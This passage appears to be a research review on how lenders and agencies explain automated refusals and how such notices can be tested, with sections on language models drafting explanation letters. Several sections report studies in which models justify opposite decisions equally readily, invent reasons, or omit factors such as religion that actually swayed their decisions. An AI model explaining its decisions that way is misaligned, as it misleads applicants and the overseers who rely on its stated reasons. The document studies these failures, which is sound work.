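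The limited evidence available suggests that simple models can be almost as accurate as complex ones, although the usual objection to them is that they make worse predictions. Besides the diabetes comparison, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest had similarly low error on the breast cancer data. In Nair and colleagues' simulation, the constrained network did slightly better than the unconstrained one. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and the new score that SCHUFA announced is much simpler than its old one.

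None of this evidence measures what a lender would lose by switching. Two of the comparisons use medical data and one uses simulated customers, and a small drop in accuracy could be expensive across millions of loans. Models with similar overall accuracy can also give different results for individuals. The two diabetes models differed on 6% of predictions, so a lender that switched between two such models would change the outcome for some applicants.

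Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the company had something to hide. A bank that uses a points table still has other reasons to say little, and US rules would still let it leave out all the exact figures the table provides.

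## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can turn a table of SHAP values or a page of rules into a readable letter for each applicant. That would remove two common excuses for boilerplate, that good explanations are hard to write and that there are too many to send. *Zara* (2025) describes one such system, which writes personal feedback for job candidates after interviews. Companies have traditionally given little or no feedback, partly because there are so many candidates and partly because they fear discrimination disputes.

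The risks depend on what information the language model has about the decision. If it rewords reasons that another program computed, it may introduce errors. If it explains a decision by a system it can't inspect, the explanation is a guess. If it makes the decision itself and then explains it, the explanation may leave out what actually influenced the decision.

### Rewording reasons from another program

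Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested the first arrangement in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained prediction models on data about borrowers, employees, school pupils and law school applicants, and from each dataset chose 100 people who had received an unfavourable result. Five language models then explained each result in up to 250 words, using the person's details, the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and the typical values of people who had succeeded.

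The researchers checked whether each text correctly stated the three inputs' values and which way each had counted, and whether it put the inputs in the right order.

| Language model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
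| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Of the errors about whether a factor helped or hurt the person, 86% presented a factor that had helped as a reason for the bad result. Most of these errors sounded sensible. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed its letter might open an account and make her position worse.

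Some models also made up reasons when the inputs gave none. For a third of the school pupils, all three inputs pointed towards passing. The two Mistral models sometimes described these strengths as risks, and wrote that pupils who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". This was partly due to the design of the test, which required an explanation of a bad result but supplied only facts in the pupil's favour. A bank could avoid this by giving the model the factors that lowered the score.

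Errors in rewording are fairly easy to catch because the correct answer is in a table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a checker that extracts the values, directions and order from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mistakes back for correction. Even after correction, the letter can be no more informative than the SHAP values behind it.

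A better model also makes fewer mistakes, but a bank would usually have to send its customers' details to an outside company to use one. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the smaller models a bank could run on its own computers were less accurate.

### Narrating a decision from outside

If the language model receives only the applicant's file and the outcome, it is in the same position as the employees at the student lender Earnest who had to work out why a lending model had refused someone. It can still write a letter without knowing how the decision was made.

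In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five language models about a decision in hiring, medical triage, credit or law and asked them to explain it, then to justify the opposite decision about the same person. They did so for 396 of 400 pairs of cases, and technical errors accounted for the other four. When a model can justify either outcome, its explanation gives the person affected no evidence of how the organisation reached its decision.

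A model that is given the decision rules in writing can work out which ones the applicant failed, but it may stop at the first one it finds.

### A true reason that leaves the family refused

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The rules bar families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a home suitable to live in, and this family fails both tests. Gemma-4-12B, a small model given the rules and the application, wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. That explanation is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the authority will refuse it again because of the home.

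Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. A student refused one kind of grant doesn't get recourse by applying for another. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{RV}(e)=1\iff \exists\,y:\ y_{F\setminus\Delta}=x_{F\setminus\Delta}\ \text{ and }\ D(y)=\text{allow}$$

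Here *x* is the application, *D* is the decision rule, *F* is the set of all facts in the application, and Δ is the set of facts that explanation *e* cites, excluding any that define the request. The formula requires that there be an application *y* that differs from *x* only in the facts in Δ and would succeed.

One can predict from the rules alone when a true reason will fail this test. Arunkumar defines a reason as a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. To get approval, the applicant must change at least one fact in every such set, because any unchanged set still guarantees refusal. An explanation that cites a single reason therefore gives recourse only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. The family's two reasons, its assets and its home, share no facts, so citing only one would not give the family recourse.

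The refused card applicant has only one reason in this sense, her card balances. If she had lost 30 points for enquiries instead of 15, either factor alone would have kept her below 640. If her letter had then named only her balances, she would still have been refused after paying them off.

Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into programs that could compute every reason for a refusal. Three sets cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and federal student aid), and the other four control access to software, such as who may edit a document. In six of the seven, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing only one of them. The exception was a set of permissions modelled on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where every reason involves the person's role, so changing the role can remove them all.

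### What 20 models wrote

Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals under these rules. For refusals with several reasons, 17,859 of the standard explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason, but in 37% of these cases, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. This share was 79% for Gemma-3-12B and 1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

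When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation named a rule that had actually caused the refusal did not show whether the explanation gave recourse. Given two explanations, only one of which gave recourse, the check picked the right one 49% of the time, no better than guessing. When there was only one reason, the same check scored 93% for the small models.

Language models used as judges had the same difficulty. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their ratings identified the ones that gave recourse little better than guessing would. The judges did much better when asked whether changing exactly the stated facts would lead to approval. GPT-6 Luna scored 97% on that question, though a weaker judge scored only 67%.

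Stronger models and models that reasoned before answering gave recourse more often. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal, "not only one", also helped all 14 open models that had room to improve. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | Same models, asked for every rule | Four open models, with reasoning | Five leading commercial models |
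|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Refusals with at least four reasons required changes to 4.5 facts on average. Official US advice on credit notices suggests giving no more than four reasons, so a lender could follow it and still leave out something that would cause the next application to be refused.

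The models also needed to be given the rules. Without them, the best open model gave recourse in 58% of cases instead of 97%, and its rate in public housing fell from 100% to 15%. The most reliable remedy was to compute all the reasons first and have the model only put them into words. Three small models averaged 95% this way. An organisation that owns its decision software can do this.

These figures don't measure how often real letters fail, because the cases are synthetic combinations of facts under simplified rules, and Arunkumar deliberately chose many with several reasons. No people read the explanations. The standard instruction asked the models to write two to four sentences for an internal log, and nine of the 11 small models did better when asked to write to the applicant at any length.

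The measure is too generous in one respect, because it gives credit for citing the right facts even if the advice about them is wrong. Thirteen models wrote explanations for the applicant, and their advice would have worked as written only 8% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. A letter that listed every changeable fact in the file as a reason for the refusal would also always pass, although it would be little better than a list of data. Arunkumar therefore reports separately how many of the cited facts had contributed to the refusal.

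### Do different groups get different explanations?

Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios in pairs that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these, mostly signalled by a name. Five models explained the same decision to both people in each pair. Veldanda compared the two explanations on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and how tentative the wording was, and reported differences on all eight. Effect sizes (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level; 0.8 counts as large.

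These effect sizes are not evidence that the models treat groups unequally. Veldanda measured the size of the gap in length or difficulty between texts, ignoring which person got the longer or harder one, and tested whether the average gap was above zero. The study did not compare names within the same group. Changing one white man's name to another would probably alter the text a little too, so the average gap would be above zero even if the models treated every group alike.

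The results that take into account the direction of the differences are more useful, but mixed. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but only eight scenarios compared religions. Explanations did not differ significantly by race. Of 25 such comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about one.

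Van den Bulck and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed only a person's stated group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The reassurance took up some of the letter's 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 15% of the less important factors in their files when the model was given their race, and 28% when it wasn't.

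Other differences between groups came from errors unrelated to labels. GPT-4o mini wrongly treated one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model correctly identified whether the most important factor helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A more accurate model can avoid this kind of error, which would remain even if people's sex were hidden. Significant differences between groups disappeared only when the researchers used the two most expensive models and also withheld the protected characteristics.

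### When the model makes the decision

When a language model decides a case, there is no table of reasons to check its explanation against. The explanation can be incomplete, like the bank's notice that left out card balances. It can also cite something that had no influence on the decision, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls "unsound".

The best evidence on omissions comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students, and write out their reasoning. For each factor that might matter, the researchers made two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without. They flagged a factor if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where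 the decision changed.

The factors the study flagged moved approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it rejected an applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, then approved the same applicant with a different religion on the grounds that other strengths outweighed that ratio. Each explanation would have looked reasonable on its own. All the gender and ethnicity effects the study flagged favoured women and minority applicants.

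These factors didn't change the decision in most cases, so the result doesn't mean that most stated reasons are misleading. The loan applications were synthetic, and a second language model judged whether each factor had been cited. When people checked a sample, that judge was right 84% of the time, and it tended to count too many factors as cited. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity far more openly than the other models, sometimes to say that it was irrelevant.

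Evidence on unsound reasons is weaker. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked models to classify financial records, including loans and bankruptcies, and to say in which direction each factor had influenced the decision. The models' answers matched the SHAP values for their decisions only slightly more than half the time, about as often as guessing would. But the models were small by current standards, and SHAP is an imperfect guide to what a model did.

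Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether the reasons models give for rejecting an option affect their choices. Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing between short profiles, then generated an explanation of what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the claims that a specific fact was missing were false. When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked the question again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, which suggests that the stated reason had some influence. A second group showed no clear effect. The profiles described quiz answers, such as films, so the result may not carry over to hiring.

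*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers do help an observer predict how they will answer related questions. This is compatible with the findings of Arcuschin and colleagues. If a lending model's output attributes a rejection to high debt, the model may well reject most people with high debt. The explanation then helps with prediction even if it leaves out a small preference for one religion, which an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about.

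### Does fluent wording hide an empty explanation?

A bank could have a model write this to the refused card applicant: "We looked closely at your long credit history, your current card balances and your recent applications, and felt that this card isn't the right fit for you at the moment." The sentence is polite and includes details from her file, but she learns no more from it than from the bank's data list, because it leaves out which of the three counted against her.

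No one appears to have tested whether fluent, personal wording makes it harder for people to recognise that a notice doesn't explain how the decision was made. Researchers could test this by giving refused applicants the same information in standard phrases and in a personal letter, then asking them what had decided their case.

Related studies suggest that the wording could matter. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to technical charts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers rated personalised feedback from a system of language models as more useful for improving their applications than feedback they had received before. Both studies measured impressions, but the text in both may actually have been more helpful.

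Readers may also take a fluent answer for an account of how the system works. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), nine participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly showed how it had arrived at its answer, especially when the text cited sources or went step by step.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates difficult maths and science exam problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57% of them, while those who also read an argument for each answer, written afterwards by another model, accepted 66%. The researchers call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That is too harsh, because acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong ones rose only from about 54% to 57%. People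 who read arguments both for and against an answer accepted no more answers than those who read none, but judged them slightly more accurately.

Lukassen and colleagues came closest to testing uninformative explanations, but they used language models in place of human readers. They found that the presence of a written explanation, whatever its content, accounted for the models' extra confidence.

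If a language model personalized the wording of each explanation, researchers would find it harder to detect boilerplate. They were able to show that Google Shopping had given the same explanation 68 million times because the paragraph was identical each time. A language model could write the same content as 68 million different paragraphs, which a search for repeated text would miss.

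## What tests would separate an informative explanation from a generic one?

A test should examine what information a notice gives about the decision, because a search for repeated text would miss boilerplate that a language model has reworded for each person. Courts and computer scientists have developed several such tests, mostly for other purposes, and two more come from standard tools. A poor notice could pass any one of these tests.

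| Test | How to run it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal adequacy | A judge tries to follow the reasons from the file to the decision | Court rulings on human officials |
| Dependence on the case | Measure how far a notice narrows down the cause, or ask readers to match notices to files | New use of standard information theory |
| Faithfulness | Rerun the model without the named factors, or with only those factors | Computer science |
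| Working advice | Change the file as the notice suggests and rerun the model | Computer science |
| Prediction | Ask readers what the model would decide in other cases | Computer science |
| Planted error | Put a false entry in a file and see whether the notice helps readers find it | New, and apparently untried on notices |

### Can a judge follow the reasons?

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a case about citizenship, sets out how judges review decisions by public bodies. A judge must be able to trace the official's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The reasons needn't be perfect, and the judge may infer a missing step from the file. But officials must justify a decision "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it". They can't send someone empty reasons and later defend the decision with internal records that the person never saw. Nor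 can the judge supply a better reason for them.

Canada's Federal Court has applied this test to visa refusals, which officers often write from templates. In *Mirrajaby*, an Iranian woman and her son wanted to spend two weeks with her husband in Canada. An officer refused them in identical letters, partly because their assets and finances were "insufficient" for the trip. The court set the refusals aside in 2025 because the family had sent detailed financial information and the officer never explained why it was not enough. It found nothing wrong with template sentences as such.

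In *Ilyas*, decided the same month, an officer told a Pakistani businessman only that the business purpose of his trip was "insufficiently substantiated". The government's lawyer suggested that the officer may have wanted documents such as an itinerary. The Federal Court (2025) agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court remits case*, reports that in the case of a student from Nepal, the court again refused to let a government lawyer fill gaps in the officer's reasons.

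This standard is stricter than US credit law. "Insufficient assets" failed it despite naming both a factor and its direction, while "length of residence" names only a factor. According to Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*, courts treat conclusions without real analysis as no reasons at all.

However, a generic notice can pass if the application was generic too. In *Rezvani Gilkolaei*, an officer refused a study permit in six template sentences. In the only meaningful one, the officer said the applicant hadn't shown how the course would benefit her. The Federal Court (2025) upheld the refusal. It found that her reasons for studying in Canada could have come from any Iranian applicant, so the officer was "entitled to respond to boilerplate with boilerplate". That seems fair when an applicant has to persuade an official, but it would be a poor rule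 for consumer credit, where everyone fills in much the same form and the decisive data often come from a credit bureau.

A false reason can also pass, because the judge checks whether the stated reasons support the decision, not whether they produced it. The businessman in *Ilyas* suspected that software had refused him because three entries in his file had the same timestamp to the second. The court found no evidence that the immigration department's tool, Chinook 3+, had decided alone. The Federal Court repeated in a later case, *Juárez*, that using the tool isn't in itself unreasonable or unfair. If a program had made such a decision and a language model had written a coherent justification for it, a judge reading the reasons would probably have found nothing wrong.

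Winning in court also doesn't produce an explanation. The businessman got a new decision from a different officer. The Iranian family didn't even get that, because the date of their trip had passed and the court saw no point in reopening their applications.

### Does the notice change with the cause?

Information theory can measure how generic a set of notices is. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses bits to measure how uncertain someone is about which of a model's inputs matter. For example, if any two of 20 inputs could be the important ones, there are 190 possible pairs and the uncertainty is about 7.6 bits. Nobody appears to have applied this measure to notices.

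Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people. The main reason is missed payments for 400 of them, high card balances for 300, recent enquiries for 200 and a short credit history for 100. For someone who knows only these totals, the uncertainty about one person's main reason is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i=1.85\text{ bits}$$

where each *p* is the share of people with that reason. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Someone who asked "Was it missed payments?", then "Was it balances?", then "Was it enquiries?" would need 1.9 questions on average. No order of questions could bring the average below 1.85.

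The information in a notice is the amount of uncertainty it removes about the reason for the decision. If the lender sends everyone the same phrase, the notice conveys no information. Suppose instead that the lender uses two phrases, "how you have handled existing credit" for missed payments and balances, and "how new your credit is" for enquiries and a short history. Reading one of these reduces a person's uncertainty from 1.85 bits to 0.97 on average, so the notice conveys 0.88 bits. Giving the exact reason would convey all 1.85.

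A matching task measures the same thing without logarithms. A tester shows a reader one notice and two files with different main reasons, and asks which file the notice belongs to. The 1,000 refusals form 350,000 such pairs of files. When the notices use the two broad phrases, both files fit the notice in 140,000 pairs, so the reader has to guess and is right half the time. Only one file fits in the other 210,000 pairs, so the reader is right 80% of the time overall.

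| What the lender sends | Information conveyed | Correct matches | Correct guesses at the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase for everyone | 0 bits | 50% | 40% |
| One of two broad phrases | 0.88 bits | 80% | 60% |
| The exact main reason | 1.85 bits | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows how often a refused applicant would identify the main reason by choosing the most common one that fits the notice.

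The information in the letters has to be measured as a share of what the lender could have conveyed, which is 48% for the two broad phrases. A fixed minimum number of bits would not work, because if the lender had refused all 1,000 people for missed payments, it could correctly send everyone the same letter, which would convey zero bits.

False notices can get a perfect score. Suppose the lender swaps missed payments with balances, and enquiries with short histories, in the reasons it gives. All 1,000 notices are now false, but they still convey 1.85 bits, because anyone who knew about the swap could work out the real reason. Readers who took the notices at face value would match only 30% of them correctly, which is worse than guessing and would expose the swap. But this check works only if the files show the true reasons. If the lender had recorded the false reasons there too, the readers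 would score 100%.

Personal details can also distort the matching task. A reader could easily match a letter that mentions "your long credit history" to the right file, even if that history did not contribute to the refusal. To prevent this, the tester would have to use pairs of files that differ only in what caused the refusal.

### What the reader already knows

The information in a notice also depends on who reads it. The card applicant knows she has never missed a payment and has a long credit history. If the lender tells her the problem is "how you have handled existing credit", she can work out that it means her balances. Someone with both missed payments and high balances who gets the same notice can't tell which mattered more.

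Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reader who has the person's data and the model's prediction, and knows how both relate to whatever the reader is trying to find out. They prove that an explanation computed from the same data and prediction can't improve this reader's decisions. Such an explanation can help only people who couldn't have worked out the same thing themselves.

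Guo and colleagues therefore value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. In the lender's case, applicants who all receive the same phrase identify the main reason correctly 40% of the time. The broad phrases raise that figure by 20 percentage points, and the exact reason raises it by 60. Real readers may gain less than these ideal figures. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

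A test that makes the wrong assumption about the reader can reward empty text. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted to measure the new information in a written explanation of an answer. They compare it with a "vacuous" sentence that merely combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model tries to predict the answer from the vacuous sentence alone, and another also sees the explanation. The score is the improvement in prediction:

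$$\mathrm{REV}=\log g(y\mid r,b)-\log g'(y\mid b)$$

Here *y* is the answer, *r* is the explanation, *b* is the vacuous sentence, and *g* and *g′* are the probabilities that the two models give the answer. Two older measures gave vacuous sentences high scores because those sentences contain the answer. REV is designed to give them low scores, but *RORA* (2024) reports that restating the question gets a very high score. *RORA* argues that the comparison should start from the question, which a human reader always has.

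None of these measures would work unchanged on refusals, because the answer is always "refused" and the applicant already knows it. A test of refusal notices has to measure how well readers can identify the reason for the refusal.

### Does the notice match what the model did?

A tester can find false notices by rerunning the model, but first has to decide what a notice means. If the stated reason is "card balances", it could mean that the applicant's balances were enough to cause the refusal, or that the bank would have approved her without them. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published measures of faithfulness and argue that the measures disagree mainly because explanations leave this unclear.

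The bank's points table shows the difference between an informative explanation and a generic one. The maximum score is 667 and the pass mark is 640, so an applicant can lose up to 27 points and still pass. The notice might name only card balances.

| Points lost for balances and enquiries | Score if only balances count | Score if balances don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 15 | 627, refused | 652, approved |
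| 40 and 30 | 627, refused | 637, refused |
| 20 and 20 | 647, approved | 647, approved |

The notice is right in both senses for the card applicant, who lost 40 and 15. For someone who lost 40 and 30, either balances or enquiries alone would have been enough to cause the refusal. For someone who lost 20 and 20, it took both.

Computer scientists call the check that keeps only the named factors "sufficiency" and the check that removes them "comprehensiveness". They usually measure how much the model's score changes, not whether it crosses a pass mark. A third measure, "infidelity", is for explanations that give each input a number, and it compares those numbers with how the score changes when the tester changes the inputs.

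$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad \mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$$\mathrm{INFD}=E_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In these formulas, *s* is the model's support for the decision, *x* is the person's file, and *R* is the set of named inputs. The first formula keeps only those inputs, and the second removes them. *φ* is the vector of the explanation's numbers, and *I* is a change to the file. A faithful explanation has low sufficiency and infidelity scores and a high comprehensiveness score.

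Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four inputs and three explanations of the same result. The model's support for the result is 20. Removing one input at a time lowers that support by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation lists the two inputs with its highest scores.

| Numbers for the four inputs | Inputs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
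|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The one whose numbers are exactly right for single changes names two inputs that, on their own, give the result almost no support. A company that could choose its own measure could report a good score for any of the three explanations.

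The data list names all four of the bank's factors. It gets the best possible result on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the bank refuses the applicant if all four count and approves her if none do. But two of the four did not hurt her application, so a tester also has to penalise a notice for naming factors that did no harm.

### What credit law settles

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a notice can narrow these choices, and they test this on the ranking method that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so it should compare the applicant with someone who would only just qualify, not with an excellent customer. One of the two methods in the official US commentary makes this comparison, which fits Congress's aim of showing people where they fell short. The argument is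 persuasive about what lenders should do, but the commentary equally accepts a comparison with all applicants.

The law doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit jointly raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

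Lenders could instead rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. That works in this example but fails where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, which supports using the comprehensiveness check. If the bank would still refuse an applicant after disregarding every reason listed in her notice, the notice has probably omitted a principal reason. The check would catch the notice that mentions only enquiries.

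### Does acting on the notice work?

An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what she can change. A tester can check a notice by altering her file as it suggests and running the model again to see whether the decision changes. The notice that mentions only the card applicant's enquiries would fail this test, while the full account would pass.

Testing whether the specific recommended change would work is stricter than testing recourse validity, which requires only that some change to the cited facts would work. When Arunkumar asked three small language models exactly what people should change, the advice worked only 59% to 64% of the time, even when the explanations cited the right facts.

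A truthful notice can also fail this test, because some people can't change what counted against them. Arunkumar examined combinations of facts about applicants that gave several reasons for refusal under three sets of US benefit rules. Depending on the rules, 45% to 86% of these refusals could not be reversed without changing something like the applicant's citizenship. Those are shares of possible combinations, not of real applicants. When nothing the person can change would reverse the refusal, the notice should say so, and a tester should count that as a pass.

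Advice that works can also hide an objectionable reason. Suppose the bank takes 20 points from an applicant for her balances and 12 for her address, leaving her with 635. The notice advises her to recover five points by paying down her cards, and doing so would get her approved. But she would never learn that the deduction for her address had led to her refusal, since without it she would have had 647 and been approved. The comprehensiveness check would miss this, because she would also pass if her balances didn't count. The sufficiency check would catch it, because her balances alone would not have led to a refusal.

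### Can a reader use it?

Checks that rerun the model test the content of a notice, not whether anyone understands it. Computer scientists often test understanding by asking readers to predict what a model would decide in other cases.

Asking readers to predict the system's decisions from an explanation is a useful test for someone planning to reapply, but a misleading explanation can do well on it. Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations matched the bail model's predictions closely even when they left out race or gender. An uninformative notice can also appear to work if most of the test cases are refusals, because a reader who always answers "refused" will usually be right. The tester would need equal numbers of refusals and approvals, and a comparison group with no notice.

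Finding an error may be a better task, because many refused applicants need to do that. The tester adds one false entry to a person's credit file, serious enough to cause a refusal, and obtains the resulting notice. A reader who knows the person's true circumstances then checks the entries in the credit report one by one until they find the error.

Suppose the report has 20 entries, five for each of the bank's four factors, and the reader starts with whatever the notice names. With no notice, or with the data list, the reader checks 10.5 entries on average. A broad phrase that covers the right factor and one other reduces the average to 5.5, and naming the right factor alone reduces it to 3. A notice that names one wrong factor raises it to 13, because the reader checks five irrelevant entries first.

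A judge would probably find this easier to interpret than bits. Generic, false and unintelligible notices all score badly on the task, since a reader who can't understand a notice does no better than one without it. The task can also show when a respectable ranking method misleads people. In the example with the joint effect, suppose the false entry concerns the applicant's credit use. A notice that names missed payments and enquiries would lead the reader to check 15.5 entries on average, about 50% more than with no notice.

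But the task doesn't show whether a notice would help someone qualify. The bare phrase "card balances" would do as well as the full explanation, though it doesn't tell the applicant how much to repay or even whether her balances were too high. The task also uses refusals that a single correction would reverse, so it can't show whether a notice covers several independent reasons.

### A minimum combination

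The table shows how six notices to the card applicant would perform if her report had 20 entries and the false one was about her balances.

| Notice | Refused on the named factors alone? | Approved without them? | Named factors that cost her points | Entries checked to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria" | No | No | None named | 10.5 |
| Data list | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 | 10.5 |
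| "Too many recent enquiries" | No | No | 1 of 1 | 13 |
| "Short credit history" (false) | No | No | 0 of 1 | 13 |
| "Card balances too high" | Yes | Yes | 1 of 1 | 3 |
| Full account | Yes | Yes | 2 of 2 | 3 |

The figure for the full account applies to a reader who starts with the larger deduction. Only the last two notices do well in every column, which suggests that at least two tests are needed: rerunning the model and giving readers a task.

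A test that reruns the decision needs both a sufficiency check and a comprehensiveness check, plus a penalty for naming factors that did not count against the applicant. The sufficiency check reruns the decision using only the factors named in the explanation. If the applicant is no longer refused, the explanation left out a contributing reason, such as the address. The comprehensiveness check reruns the decision without the named factors. If the applicant is still refused, there is a second reason that the explanation did not give. The penalty is needed because an explanation that lists all the data used would otherwise pass both checks.

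The reader task is necessary because the rerun depends on how the bank divides its data into factors. If the bank treats the whole credit file as one factor, "your credit record" passes the rerun because that factor did lower her score. The calculation in bits has the same weakness, because a lender with only one possible reason leaves no uncertainty to remove. The reader task reveals the problem, since a reader looking for an error still has 20 entries to check.

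The task given to readers in a test should match the purpose of the law. The GDPR's right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, so asking readers to find an error suits it well. US credit notices should also help people improve their applications, so testers should ask readers what they would change and rerun the model with that change.

If both of these tests are possible, the calculation in bits is useful for screening but not strictly necessary. A tester with a reliable record of the true reasons could apply it to thousands of notices without rerunning the model or recruiting readers.

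These requirements can conflict with brevity. If eight factors each take 5 points off an applicant's score, the notice would have to name six of them to account for the refusal, two more than the official US commentary suggests. An honest short notice would say that many small deductions added up and that no single one decided the case. That notice would fail a strict test, though it might be the best one available.

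Neither the rerun nor the reader task shows whether the bank had a good reason. "Your address lowered your score by 12 points" could pass both tests even if the reason was unfair. The Canadian courts' approach comes closest to testing this, because it requires a justification. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* reports that the decision in *Pepa v. Canada* failed partly because the decision-maker had not justified applying the precedents it relied on. But a judge can assess the bank's real reason only if the notice states it, so a tester would first have to check that the notice is faithful.

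## Could an auditor run these tests on real notices?

A regulator with full access to a lender could run all of these tests, but a journalist or consumer group could run very few. Most of the tests require the applicants' files or the model, and some require records of the original decisions.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notices alone | Repeated, vague or contradictory wording | Whether any stated reason is true |
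| Notices, files and outcomes | Whether a file contradicts the stated reason; whether a broad rule holds for other applicants | Often, which of several true facts decided a case |
| Queries to the model as well | Whether the stated reasons account for the refusal; whether the advice works | Whether the same model made the original decision |
| The model and the company's logs | Which data, model version and pass mark produced the decision | Anything the logs leave out or misstate |

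### Notices alone

An auditor who has only the notices can prove that they are generic. For example, a lender that uses only two phrases can convey at most one bit per notice, however many different reasons it had. But the auditor cannot prove that varied notices are informative, because a language model may have supplied the variety.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 statements of reasons from the EU's public database, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no free text said why the content broke the rule. The number rose to 24 on a stricter reading that counted only facts about the particular item. The exception was a statement about a browser extension removed for requesting two named permissions it didn't use. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

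Some of the statements were visibly wrong. One listed the content's language as German but included a keyword indicating that it wasn't in German. Another had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Software that looks only for blank fields would have accepted it.

### Notices with the applicants' files

Sometimes one file is enough to refute a stated reason. If the bank blames missed payments and the applicant's file contains none, the notice is wrong. But if she has both high balances and recent enquiries, her file can't show which of them led to the refusal, so the auditor has to compare her with other applicants.

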